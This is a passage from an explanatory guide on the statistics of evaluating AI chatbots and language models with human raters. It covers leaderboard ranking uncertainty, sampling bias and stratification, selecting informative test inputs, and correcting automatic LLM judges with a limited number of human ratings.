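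With 100 raters, the average 95% interval was about 21 points wide, while the second and third systems were only about 5 points apart in the final scores. Even the full data couldn't separate those two. On the standard Elo scale, which the scores resemble, a gap that small means the higher-scoring system wins about 50.8% of the time. Detecting that difference by comparing the two systems directly would take around 32,000 judgements.

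*DashArena* (2026), which used an automatic judge to compare eight models at building data dashboards, likewise found that its ranking was stable at the top but not in the middle. All 300 random samples of 100 tasks gave the same top model and the same top three as the full set. But the full set had only 120 tasks, so each sample contained five sixths of it, and a new set of 100 tasks would probably agree with it less well. With samples of 25 tasks, on average between two and three of the 28 pairs of models were in the wrong order.

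When the top two models are nearly tied, a few votes can decide which ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the ranking. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both removed votes, the model that moved up to first had lost to a much lower-ranked model.

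Other leaderboards were less sensitive. Changing the leader took 28 of 29,845 votes for questions about images, 61 of 24,469 for models with web search, and 92 of 3,355 on MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions. Huang and colleagues attribute MT-bench's lower sensitivity to the experts and the questions, but it also had only six models, so the top two may have been further apart.

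These are worst cases, because the method looks for the votes that matter most. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that reversing three well-chosen votes could change the leader in the same Arena data, but that changing up to 30 votes at random barely affected the overall ranking. Putting the lower model ahead by more than the confidence intervals allowed for took, on average, about 13 times as many chosen changes as simply putting it ahead.

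Leaderboards can show this uncertainty by giving each model a range of possible ranks. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calculates a confidence interval for the difference between each pair of models and treats their order as settled only if the interval excludes zero. If one of eight models is clearly worse than one other and clearly better than four, its rank is between 2 and 4. Xu and colleagues estimated ranges by re-ranking the models on random draws of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leading models each had a range of 1 to 6, and 13 models belonged to a top group that couldn't be put in order from the 500 tasks.

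Ranking many models takes more ratings than comparing two, even if the gaps between models are the same size. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would appear significantly different by chance. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of pairs. Keeping 80% power for each pair then takes a little over twice as many outputs.

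## How does the way outputs are chosen change the reported quality?

Suppose 1,600 of the chatbot's 2,000 answers respond to short questions and 400 respond to long ones. A rater would accept 90% of the answers to short questions and 40% of the answers to long ones, so the true score is 80%. An evaluator who wants enough answers of both kinds has people rate 50 of each. They accept 45 of the answers to short questions and 20 of the answers to long ones, so the plain average of the sample is 65%, which is 15 points too low. Rating 200 of each kind would still give about 65%.

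The ratings are fine, but the average is wrong because it gives both kinds equal weight, although the full set has four times as many answers to short questions. Weighting each kind by its share of the full set gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

### Inclusion probabilities and weights

An output's inclusion probability, π, is the chance that the evaluator picks it for rating. Here π is 50/1,600, or 1/32, for an answer to a short question and 50/400, or 1/8, for an answer to a long one. Each rated answer therefore stands for 1/π answers in the full set, which is 32 for the short questions and 8 for the long ones. The general formula is known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

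estimated score = (1/N) × sum of (mark / π) over the rated outputs

In the example, the sum is 45 × 32 + 20 × 8 = 1,600, and dividing by 2,000 gives 80%. The formula is right on average for any way of picking outputs, as long as every output has a known inclusion probability above zero. In a simple random sample every π is n/N, and the formula becomes the plain average.

An evaluator can easily create unequal inclusion probabilities by accident. Suppose they pick 100 of 400 conversations at random and then one random answer from each. An answer from a two-answer conversation has an inclusion probability of 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, while an answer from a 20-answer conversation has one of 1/4 × 1/20 = 1/80. If long conversations go wrong more often, the plain average of the ratings will be too high.

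Very unequal weights make the estimate less precise. If people rate 10 answers to short questions and 90 to long ones, the weighted score is still right on average, but its standard error is 7.6 points because ten ratings represent 80% of the full set. The standard error is 3.6 points for the sample with 50 of each and 3.9 points for a simple random sample of 100.

Weighting can't correct for leaving out outputs that had no chance of selection. If people rate only answers to short questions, the sample contains no evidence of how the chatbot handles long ones. Weighting also fails when nobody knows the selection probabilities, as when a colleague picks answers that look interesting.

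### What convenient samples do to the score

When an evaluator leaves out part of the full set, the size of the bias depends on how much is missing and how different it is:

bias = share left out × (score of the part kept − score of the part left out)

For the sample of short questions, this is 0.2 × (90 − 40) = 10 points. The table gives the average score that different choices would produce in the running example:

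| Answers that people rate | Average score |
|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 80% |
| First 100 in a file sorted by question length, shortest first | about 90% |
| Short questions only | 90% |
| Random sample without the longest 5% of questions | about 82% |
| Random sample after someone deletes 100 error messages | 84% |
| Long questions only | 40% |

Files are usually ordered by something, such as date, customer, topic or length, so the first 100 outputs are rarely typical. Readers often can't check whether researchers avoided this problem. In *Better than Random*, Ruan, Pu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 1,404 papers from language technology conferences and found 270 in which people had rated only part of a dataset. Of these, 60.7% used random sampling, and the other 39.3% didn't say how they chose the outputs.

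Researchers may drop long inputs because they take more time to process and read. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), which compares models' writing with people's, excluded the 5% of texts with the longest accompanying information, such as story prompts, to limit the length of the models' prompts (3% for one small collection of spoken English). The researchers then drew 1,000 random sets from the remaining texts and compared them with the whole collection, including the long texts, on six measures of linguistic style. This comparison is a sensible precaution, and leaving out 5% of outputs can shift a percentage by at most about 5 points. But a set that matches the full collection in style may still differ from it in how well models do.

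The error messages in the table are for a chatbot that timed out on 100 of its 2,000 questions. A user who gets an error message has not received an acceptable answer, so these belong among the 400 failures. Removing them before sampling raises the score from 1,600 out of 2,000 to 1,600 out of 1,900. Before their experiments on sampling, Ruan and colleagues also discarded items that were missing a system's output, a human score or a reference text. That may be harmless if the gaps are clerical, but not if systems tend to produce no output for the hardest inputs.

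Researchers can also leave out ratings they have already collected. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined a 2024 paper on min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next word. People had scored the quality and diversity of texts produced by min-p and two older methods, but the paper left out the scores for one of the older methods, which made up a third of all those collected. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with both older methods in 12 tests and found that it had a significant advantage in five, or in one after correcting for the number of tests. When participants described which method they preferred, more named the omitted one than min-p. The original analysis had also pooled all the conditions, including one in which the rival method had poorly chosen settings.

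Sets of hard or flagged outputs have legitimate uses, but scores on them don't show how a model performs in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports safety results on conversations built around cases that earlier models had handled badly. The model avoided prohibited harassment in 82.2% of them and failed in 17.8%. On conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of the model's turns might violate the same policy, roughly one three-hundredth of the first rate. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the second is a share of all turns, on any subject. It also relies on automatic labels and a method that OpenAI calls experimental and sometimes significantly biased. Still, no plausible correction would make 17.8% a fair estimate of the failure rate in everyday conversations, and OpenAI warns against reading it that way.

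The same document shows that using a hard set can lower models' scores without changing their ranking. Five OpenAI models scored between 50.9 and 57.7 on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, and between 25.4 and 34.7 on its hard version. Each model scored 22 to 26 points lower on the hard version, but the models ranked in the same order on both.

A random sample can also mislead if the evaluator draws several and keeps one. If a team has people rate five random samples of 100 answers and reports only the best result, a chatbot with a true score of 80% will appear to score about 84.5%. Ruan and colleagues mention this manipulation as a weakness of random sampling. A team can rule it out by fixing the sample size and the random seed (the number that determines a computer's random draw) before rating starts, and by publishing the list of sampled outputs.

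### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the full set into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The estimate is the average of the groups' sample scores, weighted by the groups' sizes:

estimated score = sum over groups of (group's share of the full set × score of its sample)

The simplest version is proportional allocation, which gives each group the same share of the sample as it has of the full set. For 100 ratings, that means 80 answers to short questions and 20 to long ones. Every answer then has a 1 in 20 chance of being selected, so the plain average needs no reweighting.

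Proportional allocation removes one source of random error. A simple random sample of 100 contains 20 answers to long questions on average, but it could contain 12 or 28. The expected score is 84% with 12 and 76% with 28. Fixing the number at 20 leaves only the random variation in which answers are picked within each group.

The marks' total variance of 0.16 splits the same way. Differences between the two groups account for 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and differences within the groups account for the other 0.12. Stratifying removes the between-group part from the sampling error, so the standard error falls from 3.9 points to 3.4 (or from 4.0 to 3.5 without the finite population correction). A simple random sample would need about 131 answers to be as precise.

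The gain from stratifying depends on how much the groups' scores differ. If the chatbot had scored 82% on short questions and 72% on long ones, the difference between groups would make up only 1% of the variance, and stratifying would barely improve the estimate.

In theory an evaluator can do slightly better by taking more outputs from groups whose marks vary more. The allocation with the lowest variance, known as Neyman allocation, is:

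number from a group = n × (group size × group's standard deviation) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

The standard deviation is 0.30 for the short questions and 0.49 for the long ones, so the short questions get 71 ratings and the long ones get 29. This lowers the standard error from 3.4 points to 3.3. For this tiny gain, the evaluator has to know the standard deviations before any outputs are rated and has to weight the results again.

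Stratifying also guarantees that small groups appear in the sample. If 40 of the 2,000 answers are in Welsh, about one in eight simple random samples of 100 will contain none of them. Proportional allocation would include two, which is too few to assess the chatbot's Welsh reliably. A team that needs a separate score for Welsh has to sample more Welsh answers and give each one less weight in the overall score.

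An evaluator who has already drawn a simple random sample can still use the groups. If the sample contains 28 answers to long questions, weighting the two groups' scores by 0.8 and 0.2 corrects most of the error caused by the imbalance. This is called post-stratification, and it works well if each group has a reasonable number of ratings.

### Stratification tested on real ratings

In the translation experiment described in the second section, Saldías and colleagues also tested whether these methods could predict a rater's full score better than simple random samples. They grouped segments in two ways. The first put segments from the same document together, because they tend to be similar. The second sorted segments by their average score on ten automatic metrics (programs that score a translation) and divided the list into groups of about 80.

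They also tried adjusting the estimate after sampling, using the difference between the sampled segments' automatic scores and those of the full set. (The next section explains this adjustment, called a control variate.) The table gives the average distance, in points, between the estimate and the rater's full score:

| Method | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 0.171 | 0.290 |
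| Groups by document, proportional | 0.158 | 0.250 |
| Groups by metric score, proportional | 0.157 | 0.246 |
| Groups by document, "optimal" allocation | 0.213 | 0.356 |
| Random sample with metric adjustment | 0.158 | 0.246 |
| Groups by document, proportional, with metric adjustment | 0.147 | 0.224 |

Proportional groups reduced the error by 8% for German and 14% to 15% for Chinese. Adding the adjustment brought the reduction to 14% for German and 23% for Chinese. On newer data from 2021, the combined method reduced the error by 7% for German, 21% for Chinese and 7% for English to Russian. Because error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, collecting about a third more ratings would also reduce it by 14%, and collecting about a sixth more would reduce it by 7%.

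The "optimal" allocation, Neyman's, had about a quarter more error than a simple random sample. Its formula uses each group's standard deviation, which Saldías and colleagues had to estimate from the automatic metrics. When those estimates are wrong, the formula concentrates ratings in the wrong groups, and in small samples it can leave some groups with no ratings.

When the researchers re-estimated each group's variation from the human scores as they came in, the error rose to 0.231 for German and 0.418 for Chinese, the worst results in the study. They left the cause as an open question, but small groups make this kind of failure likely. If the chatbot's first five answers to short questions are all acceptable, which happens 59% of the time, the group's estimated variation is zero, and the formula stops sampling from it.

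On a single draw, even the best method is often less accurate than a simple random sample. If errors roughly follow a bell curve, a method with a 14% smaller average error lands closer to the true value only about 55% of the time, and one with a 23% smaller error about 58% of the time. So an evaluator who stratifies once can't count on a more accurate result. But proportional allocation takes almost no extra work and is hardly ever worse on average, so it makes sense to use it whenever the outputs can be grouped sensibly.

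Outputs can be grouped by something as simple as length. In the Chinese data, translation length had a correlation of 0.44 with the human score, about as high as the ten automatic metrics, which ranged from 0.43 to 0.47. In the German data, length had a lower correlation than all ten, at 0.22 compared with 0.28 to 0.41.

### Picking outputs that distinguish models

Stratified sampling is a way to estimate a score. An evaluator who only wants to know which model is best might instead look for the inputs where people's ratings will best distinguish the models. If every model answers a question perfectly, rating those answers doesn't help show which model is better.

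Zouhar and colleagues compared several ways of finding informative inputs before anyone rates the outputs. Each method gives every input a utility, a number for how useful it should be, and the evaluator takes the inputs with the highest utility until the budget runs out. People then rate every model's output for those inputs. The methods use different signs of usefulness:

- Metric variance is how much an automatic metric's scores differ between models on the same input. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for three models have a variance of 0.06, while three scores of 0.9 have a variance of zero.
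- Metric consistency is how well the order of the models on one input matches their order over all inputs, according to the metric.
- Output diversity is how different the models' texts are from one another. It needs no quality metric, only a way of measuring how similar two texts are.
- Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates how hard each input is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones.

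In the version of item response theory that they used, a model's expected score on an input is:

expected score = c / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the input's difficulty, a is how sharply the input separates weaker models from stronger ones, and c is the highest score anyone can reach on it. For example, if two models have abilities of 0 and 0.5, and an input has b = 0 and c = 1, their expected scores are 50% and 56% when a is 0.5, but 50% and 88% when a is 4. The program estimates all these values from automatic scores and uses a × b as the utility, so it tends to select inputs that are hard and also separate models well.

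Zouhar and colleagues tested the methods on existing human ratings, so they could check each subset against the ranking from the full set. The translation data covered nine language pairs from a 2023 competition, and the summarization data covered 17 models on 100 articles. They used soft pairwise accuracy to measure agreement. It compares the subset and the full set on each pair of models and accounts for how certain each result is. The table shows how much data each method needed to match the accuracy of a random sample, averaged over subsets of 5% to 50%. In the last column, the program had to choose source texts before any model had translated them, using what it learned from earlier competitions.

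| Method | Translation | Summarization | Translation, source texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lowest average metric score | 85% | 74% | 107% |
| Metric variance | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Metric consistency | 71% | 71% | 90% |
| Output diversity | 77% | 89% | 79% |
| Item response theory | 87% | 99.5% | 92% |

The best method therefore saved nearly 30% of the ratings in both tasks. The gains in accuracy were small. When Zouhar and colleagues took equal numbers of texts from each subject area, random selection had an accuracy of 91.3% and the best method 93.2%. Accuracy rises slowly with more ratings, so random selection would need many more of them to gain those two or so points.

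Ruan and colleagues report a larger advantage for a method that combines selection with stratification. Their program, CASF, ranks the inputs by predicted quality, cuts the ranking into equal slices and takes one input from each slice, avoiding near-duplicates. People rate the outputs for these inputs, and the program uses the ratings to improve its predictions before the next round. With half of each dataset rated in five rounds, CASF's ranking of the systems had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the ranking from the full dataset, compared with 0.68 for random samples. Ruan and colleagues call this a 41% improvement in their conclusion, but 0.83 is only 22% higher than 0.68. CASF identified the best system in 93% of cases, compared with 76% for random samples.

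Several results give reason to doubt that CASF would do this well elsewhere. Its advantage depended heavily on the settings. Using four rounds of equal size instead of five lowered the correlation to 0.76, and using six lowered it to 0.72. In tests with a fixed number of inputs, it was clearly ahead at 50 (0.72 compared with 0.65) but not at 100 (0.751 compared with 0.748). It was also barely better than random sampling at preserving which differences between systems were statistically significant (60.3% accuracy compared with 59.9%).

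Some of the correlations also look too low to be right. For 13 Chinese-to-English translation systems, rankings based on 90% of the data had a correlation with the full ranking of only 0.41 for random samples and 0.10 for CASF. A random 90% of the data overlaps so much with the full set that the expected correlation is about 0.8 even if all the systems are equally good. The correlations may have come from lists of systems sorted by score instead of from each system's rank, which would fit the numbers in the paper's worked example. Swapping two neighbours among five systems should give a correlation of 0.8, but this mistake can reduce it to 0.

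Ruan and colleagues' most quoted finding, which doesn't depend on these correlations, is that in 14 of their 16 datasets, five random samples didn't all give the same ranking of systems. Such disagreement is expected when some systems are nearly tied, as the previous section described, and even a carefully chosen subset can't establish an order that the full data barely supports.

### Limits of informative subsets

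A subset built to separate models usually gives the wrong score for each of them. The old and new chatbot versions from the previous section have true scores of 80% and 84% and get different marks on about 15% of questions. If an evaluator could pick exactly those questions, the new version would score 63% and the old one 37%. The order would be right, but both scores would be far too low and the gap would be 27 points instead of 4.

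Weighting can't repair this, because the program takes the top of a list. The chosen inputs have an inclusion probability of 1 and the others have 0. A team that wants both a ranking and a score could instead give promising inputs a higher chance and every other input a smaller one, and then weight the results. (Teams that search for rare failures use the same idea, as a later section explains.)

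The methods based on metrics also need a good metric. Zouhar and colleagues repeated the translation test with 25 metrics and found that simple ones, which count matching words or characters, made selection no better than random or even worse. If one model makes a kind of mistake that the metric doesn't detect, the program won't prioritise inputs where it happens, and human raters may never see it. Metric consistency seems especially prone to this problem, since it favours inputs where the scores match the metric's overall ranking of the models.

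Another problem with picking the hardest inputs is that they are difficult to identify automatically. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that in a 2024 competition, the best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100 out of 100, which leaves little room to show improvement. The paper therefore tested ways to find harder texts automatically. The best program's predictions had an average rank correlation of only 0.18 with difficulty as measured by human scores. Text length alone reached 0.12, and GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, reached 0.08 when asked how hard each text would be to translate.

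The texts these programs picked as harder were mostly longer. Predicted difficulty correlated with length at 0.61 to 0.66 for every method except the one based on length itself, while real difficulty correlated with length at only 0.22. Longer texts take more time to rate, so rating fewer texts may not save much time.

When Zouhar and colleagues gave every method the same estimated rating time instead of the same number of texts, the other methods lost most of their advantage over random selection. Random selection rose by 2.3 points to an accuracy of 93.9%, presumably because the program could now fit in more, shorter texts, and the other methods reached 94.4% to 94.8%. Choosing texts that were quick to rate therefore helped a ranking about as much as choosing informative ones. But a sample of mostly short texts would give a biased score, as in the running example.

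Hard subsets can also be unfair to particular models. Suppose an evaluator uses the 400 questions that the old chatbot got wrong to compare it with an equally good new one. If the two chatbots' marks have a correlation of 0.5, the new one will get 40% of these questions right, while the old one gets none. Zouhar and colleagues warn of a milder form of this problem when an evaluator uses a few models to find hard inputs and then tests those same models alongside others. Similar models can be disadvantaged too, because they tend to struggle with the same inputs. The researchers advise against selecting by lowest metric score, partly because of this unfairness and partly because it adds rating time.

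A test made of texts that machines find hard could also make human translations look better by comparison than they would on ordinary texts. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* found that four AI systems were more likely to do badly on the same texts as each other (correlations of 0.15 to 0.22) than on the same texts as a human translator (0.11 to 0.14).

### Random sampling as the default

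Random sampling requires no metric, earlier results or assumptions about which outputs matter. On average, a random sample matches the full set on every characteristic, including ones nobody recorded. The same ratings can be used to score a model, compare models or break down results by topic, and the margins of error in the earlier sections apply directly. With a hand-picked or program-picked subset, an evaluator has no comparable way to calculate how far the result might be from the full set's.

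Random sampling is also hard to beat by much. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) tested ways of choosing subsets of a benchmark for audio models, measuring how closely models' scores on each subset correlated with their scores on the full benchmark. Random samples of 200 items reached an average correlation of 0.959. Across the sizes tested, random sampling did better than selection by variance and a method that learned from earlier models' results. The test used benchmark scores, not human ratings, but Zouhar and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which random selection was a strong baseline.

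Alternatives to random sampling are most justified when ratings are expensive, many models are competing, only their order matters and a good automatic metric exists. A competition organiser in that position could reasonably choose outputs by metric consistency or output diversity, and so need at least a fifth fewer ratings. The organiser should then publish a ranking without percentages, because readers might mistake those for the models' ordinary quality.

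For the chatbot, a proportionally stratified random sample is the better choice. The team would divide the 2,000 answers by question length, draw 80 at random from the answers to short questions and 20 from the answers to long ones, and count error messages as unacceptable. If it also wants to study difficult questions, it can have people rate some of those answers separately and report two scores, as OpenAI does for challenging and representative conversations.

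## How much human rating can an automatic judge replace?

An automatic judge can replace perhaps a third to a half of the human ratings if its scores follow them closely, but almost none if it is weak. Even with a good judge, people still have to rate a random sample, because the judge's error can only be measured against their ratings.

Suppose a language model judges all 2,000 of the chatbot's answers and accepts 86% of them, while the rater in the running example would accept 80%. The textbook margin of error for the 86% is only ±1.5 points, even though that score is 6 points too high.

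### Measuring the judge's error and removing it

To correct the score, the team has a person rate a random sample of the same answers and checks how the judge did on them. Suppose these are the results for 100 answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater accepts | 82 | 2 | 84 |
| Rater rejects | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

The judge accepted 89% of the sample and the rater accepted 84%, so the judge scores 5 points too high on average. Subtracting 5 points from the judge's 86% for the full set gives 81%. That is closer to the true 80% than the rater's 84%, which was too high because the sample happened to contain too many good answers. The judge's scores also suggest that the sample was better than average, since the judge accepted 89% of it but only 86% of the full set.

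The control-variate estimator is a more general version of this correction, with a weight λ that sets how much the judge's marks count:

estimated score = human score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on the full set − judge's score on the sample)

If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human ratings, and if λ is 1, it is the 81% above. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is, because the two judge scores in the brackets are equal on average over repeated random samples. The estimate is most precise when λ is the covariance of the human and judge marks divided by the variance of the judge's marks. In this sample that is 0.0724/0.0979, or 0.74, which gives an estimate of 84 + 0.74 × (86 − 89) = 81.8%.

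With the best λ, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = (σ²/n) × (1 − ρ²) × (N − n)/(N − 1)

This is the formula for a random sample multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge marks. Suppose that over all 2,000 answers, the judge accepts 97.5% of the acceptable ones and 40% of the unacceptable ones. Then ρ is 0.66 and ρ² is 0.44. The margin for 100 ratings shrinks from ±7.6 points to ±5.7, which would otherwise take about 172 ratings. (Saldías and colleagues used this adjustment in the translation experiment, with automatic metrics that had much lower correlations with human scores.)

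Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same correction. The original version subtracts the judge's whole average error, as in the 81% estimate, and a later version called PPI++ chooses λ from the data. Both usually average the judge's marks over only the outputs that people didn't rate, which changes the best λ slightly.

Kim uses a doubly robust estimator, a method from research on missing data. It treats the 1,900 unrated answers as having missing human marks. The evaluator first uses the judge's mark to predict the human mark for every answer, and then corrects the predictions with the answers that people rated:

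estimated score = average prediction over the full set + (1/N) × sum of (human mark − prediction)/π over the rated outputs

Here π is the inclusion probability. In a simple random sample, π is n/N, so the second part is the average prediction error in the sample. If the prediction is a + λ × (judge's mark), the constant a cancels and the formula becomes the control-variate estimator.

The running example gives the same result this way. The rater accepted 82 of the 89 answers that the judge accepted (92.1%) and 2 of the 11 that it rejected (18.2%). If we use those shares as predictions, the average error in the sample is zero, so the estimate is 0.86 × 92.1% + 0.14 × 18.2% = 81.8%. This is also post-stratification, with the judge's verdicts as the groups.

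A doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the inclusion probabilities are correct. As Kim points out, an evaluator who draws the sample knows the inclusion probabilities, so a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but not biased.

### An early test and the effect of rating noise

The first large test of this idea on generated text was *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018), which collected 10,000 judgements from crowd workers on news summaries and answers to questions. The automatic metrics of the time reduced the number of human judgements needed by only 7% to 13%.

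Their formula shows two reasons why the savings were so small:

variance = [output variance × (1 − ρ²) + rating noise] / n

In this version, ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average opinion of many raters, rather than one person's rating. The first problem was that ρ was low, at 0.31 for one question-answering system. Most of the metrics counted words that an output shared with a reference text, so they gave low scores to good answers that were worded differently. Of 1,455 distinct answers from the systems tested, 56% were correct but scored below 0.5 on such a metric.

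The second problem was rating noise, which no metric can remove. A perfect metric would predict the average opinion of an output, but not which rater would get it or whether that rater would misread it. For the overall quality of summaries, output variance and rating noise were both 0.28, so even a perfect metric could only halve the number of ratings needed. In the running example, output variance is 0.10 and noise is 0.06, so 100 ratings with a perfect judge would be at most as precise as 267 ratings without one.

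Chaganty and colleagues also estimated the savings from solving one problem at a time. Without rating noise, the existing metrics would have saved 30% to 41% of the ratings. With the actual noise and a perfect metric, the saving would have been 58% to 86%. The second range is probably too optimistic, because the perfect metric was the average of the same two or three ratings it was supposed to predict, so it shared some of their noise.

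Giving workers a different task can reduce the noise. When they edited a summary to fix its faults instead of rating its overall quality, noise relative to output variance fell from 1.00 to 0.36. But the cost per summary rose from about $0.15 to $0.40, and the amount of editing a summary needs is a slightly different measure from how good people think it is.

Chaganty and colleagues proved that, given these variances and correlations, no other unbiased estimator using the same metric has a lower worst-case variance. Larger savings therefore require a better judge, less noisy ratings or extra information about the outputs.

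### Planning the number of ratings

Kim turns the variance formula into a way of planning a study. Suppose an evaluator would need n* human ratings without a judge. If the judge scores N outputs, the number of human ratings needed is:

n = n* × (1 − R²) / (1 − R² × n*/N)

R² is the squared correlation between the human marks and the best predictions from the judge's scores. Since it refers to individual human marks, it already includes the effect of rating noise. The same formula holds whether the target is the full set or future outputs. To match the precision of 200 human ratings, an evaluator needs:

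| R² | Judge scores 400 outputs | Judge scores 2,000 | Judge scores an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 190 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.2 | 178 | 164 | 160 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

The last column, n* × (1 − R²), is the minimum number of human ratings needed, however many outputs the judge scores. Having the judge score ten times as many outputs as people rate gives 90% of the variance reduction that unlimited judging would.

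How much this saves depends on the price of a human rating. With an R² of 0.7, 65 clinician ratings replace 200, which reduces the cost from $3,333 to $1,083. The judge adds $34 for 2,000 answers, at the first section's price of $0.017 per output. With crowd workers at $0.29 per rating, 200 ratings cost $58, while 65 ratings plus the judge cost $53.

An evaluator has to know R² in advance to plan how many ratings to collect, and a small pilot gives a poor estimate. If the true R² is 0.44, as in the running example, a pilot of 30 answers could easily give anything from about 0.2 to 0.7. An evaluator who believed a pilot result of 0.68 would collect 69 ratings, expecting the precision of 200, but would get the precision of only about 120. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low R² or checking a range of values.

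### How closely judges match people

In recent results, R² has ranged from almost zero to about 0.4. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 predict people's votes on Chatbot Arena between answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and answers from another model. The error rates they report imply that GPT-5.2 agreed with about 73% of the votes when the other model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which makes R² about 0.22. When the other model was Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.2 agreed with only 56% to 58% of the votes, and R² was about 0.02.

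These error rates are very rough because Chen and colleagues estimated them from just 41 to 49 votes per contest. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, did better than GPT-5.2 on the Flash contest, but that could easily be chance. People also disagree about which chatbot answer is better, so even a perfect judge would not match every vote.

In that test, the judge doesn't seem to have reduced the amount of human rating needed. The best corrections gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide. A textbook interval from each sample's human votes alone would have been only 23 to 26 points wide.

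Judges can do better on more clearly defined tasks. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, measured how many of the top four results of a shopping search were relevant. With 30 human-labelled searches, adding judgements by Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, reduced the standard error from 4.45 points to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled searches would give without the judge. Judging 60,000 searches cost $946, but judging 3,000, which would cost about $47 at the same rate, gave almost the same precision. Divekar also ranked three versions of a working search system, using 100 human labels to correct the judge's scores. The uncorrected scores couldn't separate the versions, but a test on real customers confirmed the ranking from the corrected scores.

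Arawjo recommends an R² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. For yes-or-no marks, these values correspond to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43. In simulations, an R² of 0.4 made each human label worth about 1.5 labels. Kim argues that even a modest R² reduces the number of ratings. They differ mainly over whether a small saving justifies building and checking a judge. For expensive clinicians, an R² of 0.2 saves 36 of 200 ratings, or $600, which could be worthwhile if the judge already exists, but the same reduction clearly isn't worthwhile for crowd workers.

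The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems and tested the judge's raw scores for significant differences. On graded scales, false positives were most common when agreement between the judge and people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call almost perfect. With yes-or-no marks, false positives still occurred in about 37% of cases at a kappa of 0.81. A slight bias toward one system can produce a significant difference when the judge's scores have too little random error to hide it.

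### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that no method of correcting a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The judge's accuracy is the share of outputs it marks correctly, and the model's accuracy is the share of its outputs that are correct. The limit plausibly applies to the newest models, because the available judges may be less capable.

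The reason is easiest to see with yes-or-no marks. People accept 80% of the chatbot's answers, so a judge that accepted everything would agree with them on 80%. If a real judge agrees with people on no more than 80%, at least half of the answers it rejects must be acceptable, since otherwise its rejections would raise its agreement above 80%. The most informative judge that meets this condition rejects all 400 unacceptable answers and 400 acceptable ones. Its marks have an R² of 0.375, so it can save at most 37.5% of the ratings.

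For a model whose outputs are acceptable with probability p, the same argument gives:

R² ≤ 1 − 1/(2p)

The limit is 0.47 when p is 95%, and it approaches 0.5 as p approaches 100%. (This assumes that the judge does better than chance. A judge that was reliably wrong would be very useful, because the evaluator could reverse its marks.)

The limit doesn't apply if the judge is more accurate than the model. The judge in the running example agrees with the rater on 90% of answers, and its R² of 0.44 is above the 0.375 limit. A judge may be more accurate than the model because it has a reference answer, or because checking an answer is easier than producing one.

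The limit also doesn't apply to votes between two closely matched models, because any judge that beats chance is more accurate than always picking the same model, which agrees with only about half of the votes. But the savings may still be small. If a judge agrees with a share a of the votes for each model, R² is (2a − 1)², so the judge has to agree with about 85% of votes to halve the number of ratings.

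Dorner and colleagues also measured the savings on real data and found them even smaller than the theoretical limit.

### Corrections based on few ratings

With very few human ratings, the corrected score's interval can be too narrow. PPI's usual intervals rely on the central limit theorem, and the evaluator must also estimate λ from the same few ratings. Here, the 15-output minimum in Arawjo's software applies to human-rated outputs, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each model in a comparison. When ratings are scarce, the software also stabilizes λ by pulling it towards a less variable value. In about 3.7 million simulated tests with no real difference between systems, the corrected tests kept the false positive rate close to the intended 5%.

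If the judge and the rater agree on every answer in a small sample, the estimated error is zero and appears to have no uncertainty. Yet a judge that is wrong about 5% of answers would get all the answers in a sample of 30 right 21% of the time. To correct for this, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary answers for each model, one on which the judge was too generous and one on which it was too harsh.

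Reusing the ratings to improve the judge also makes it look better than it is. If a team reads the disagreements, rewrites the judge's instructions and then calculates the correction from the same 100 answers, the new instructions may work for those answers but not for the other 1,900. Arawjo recommends tuning the judge on separate data.

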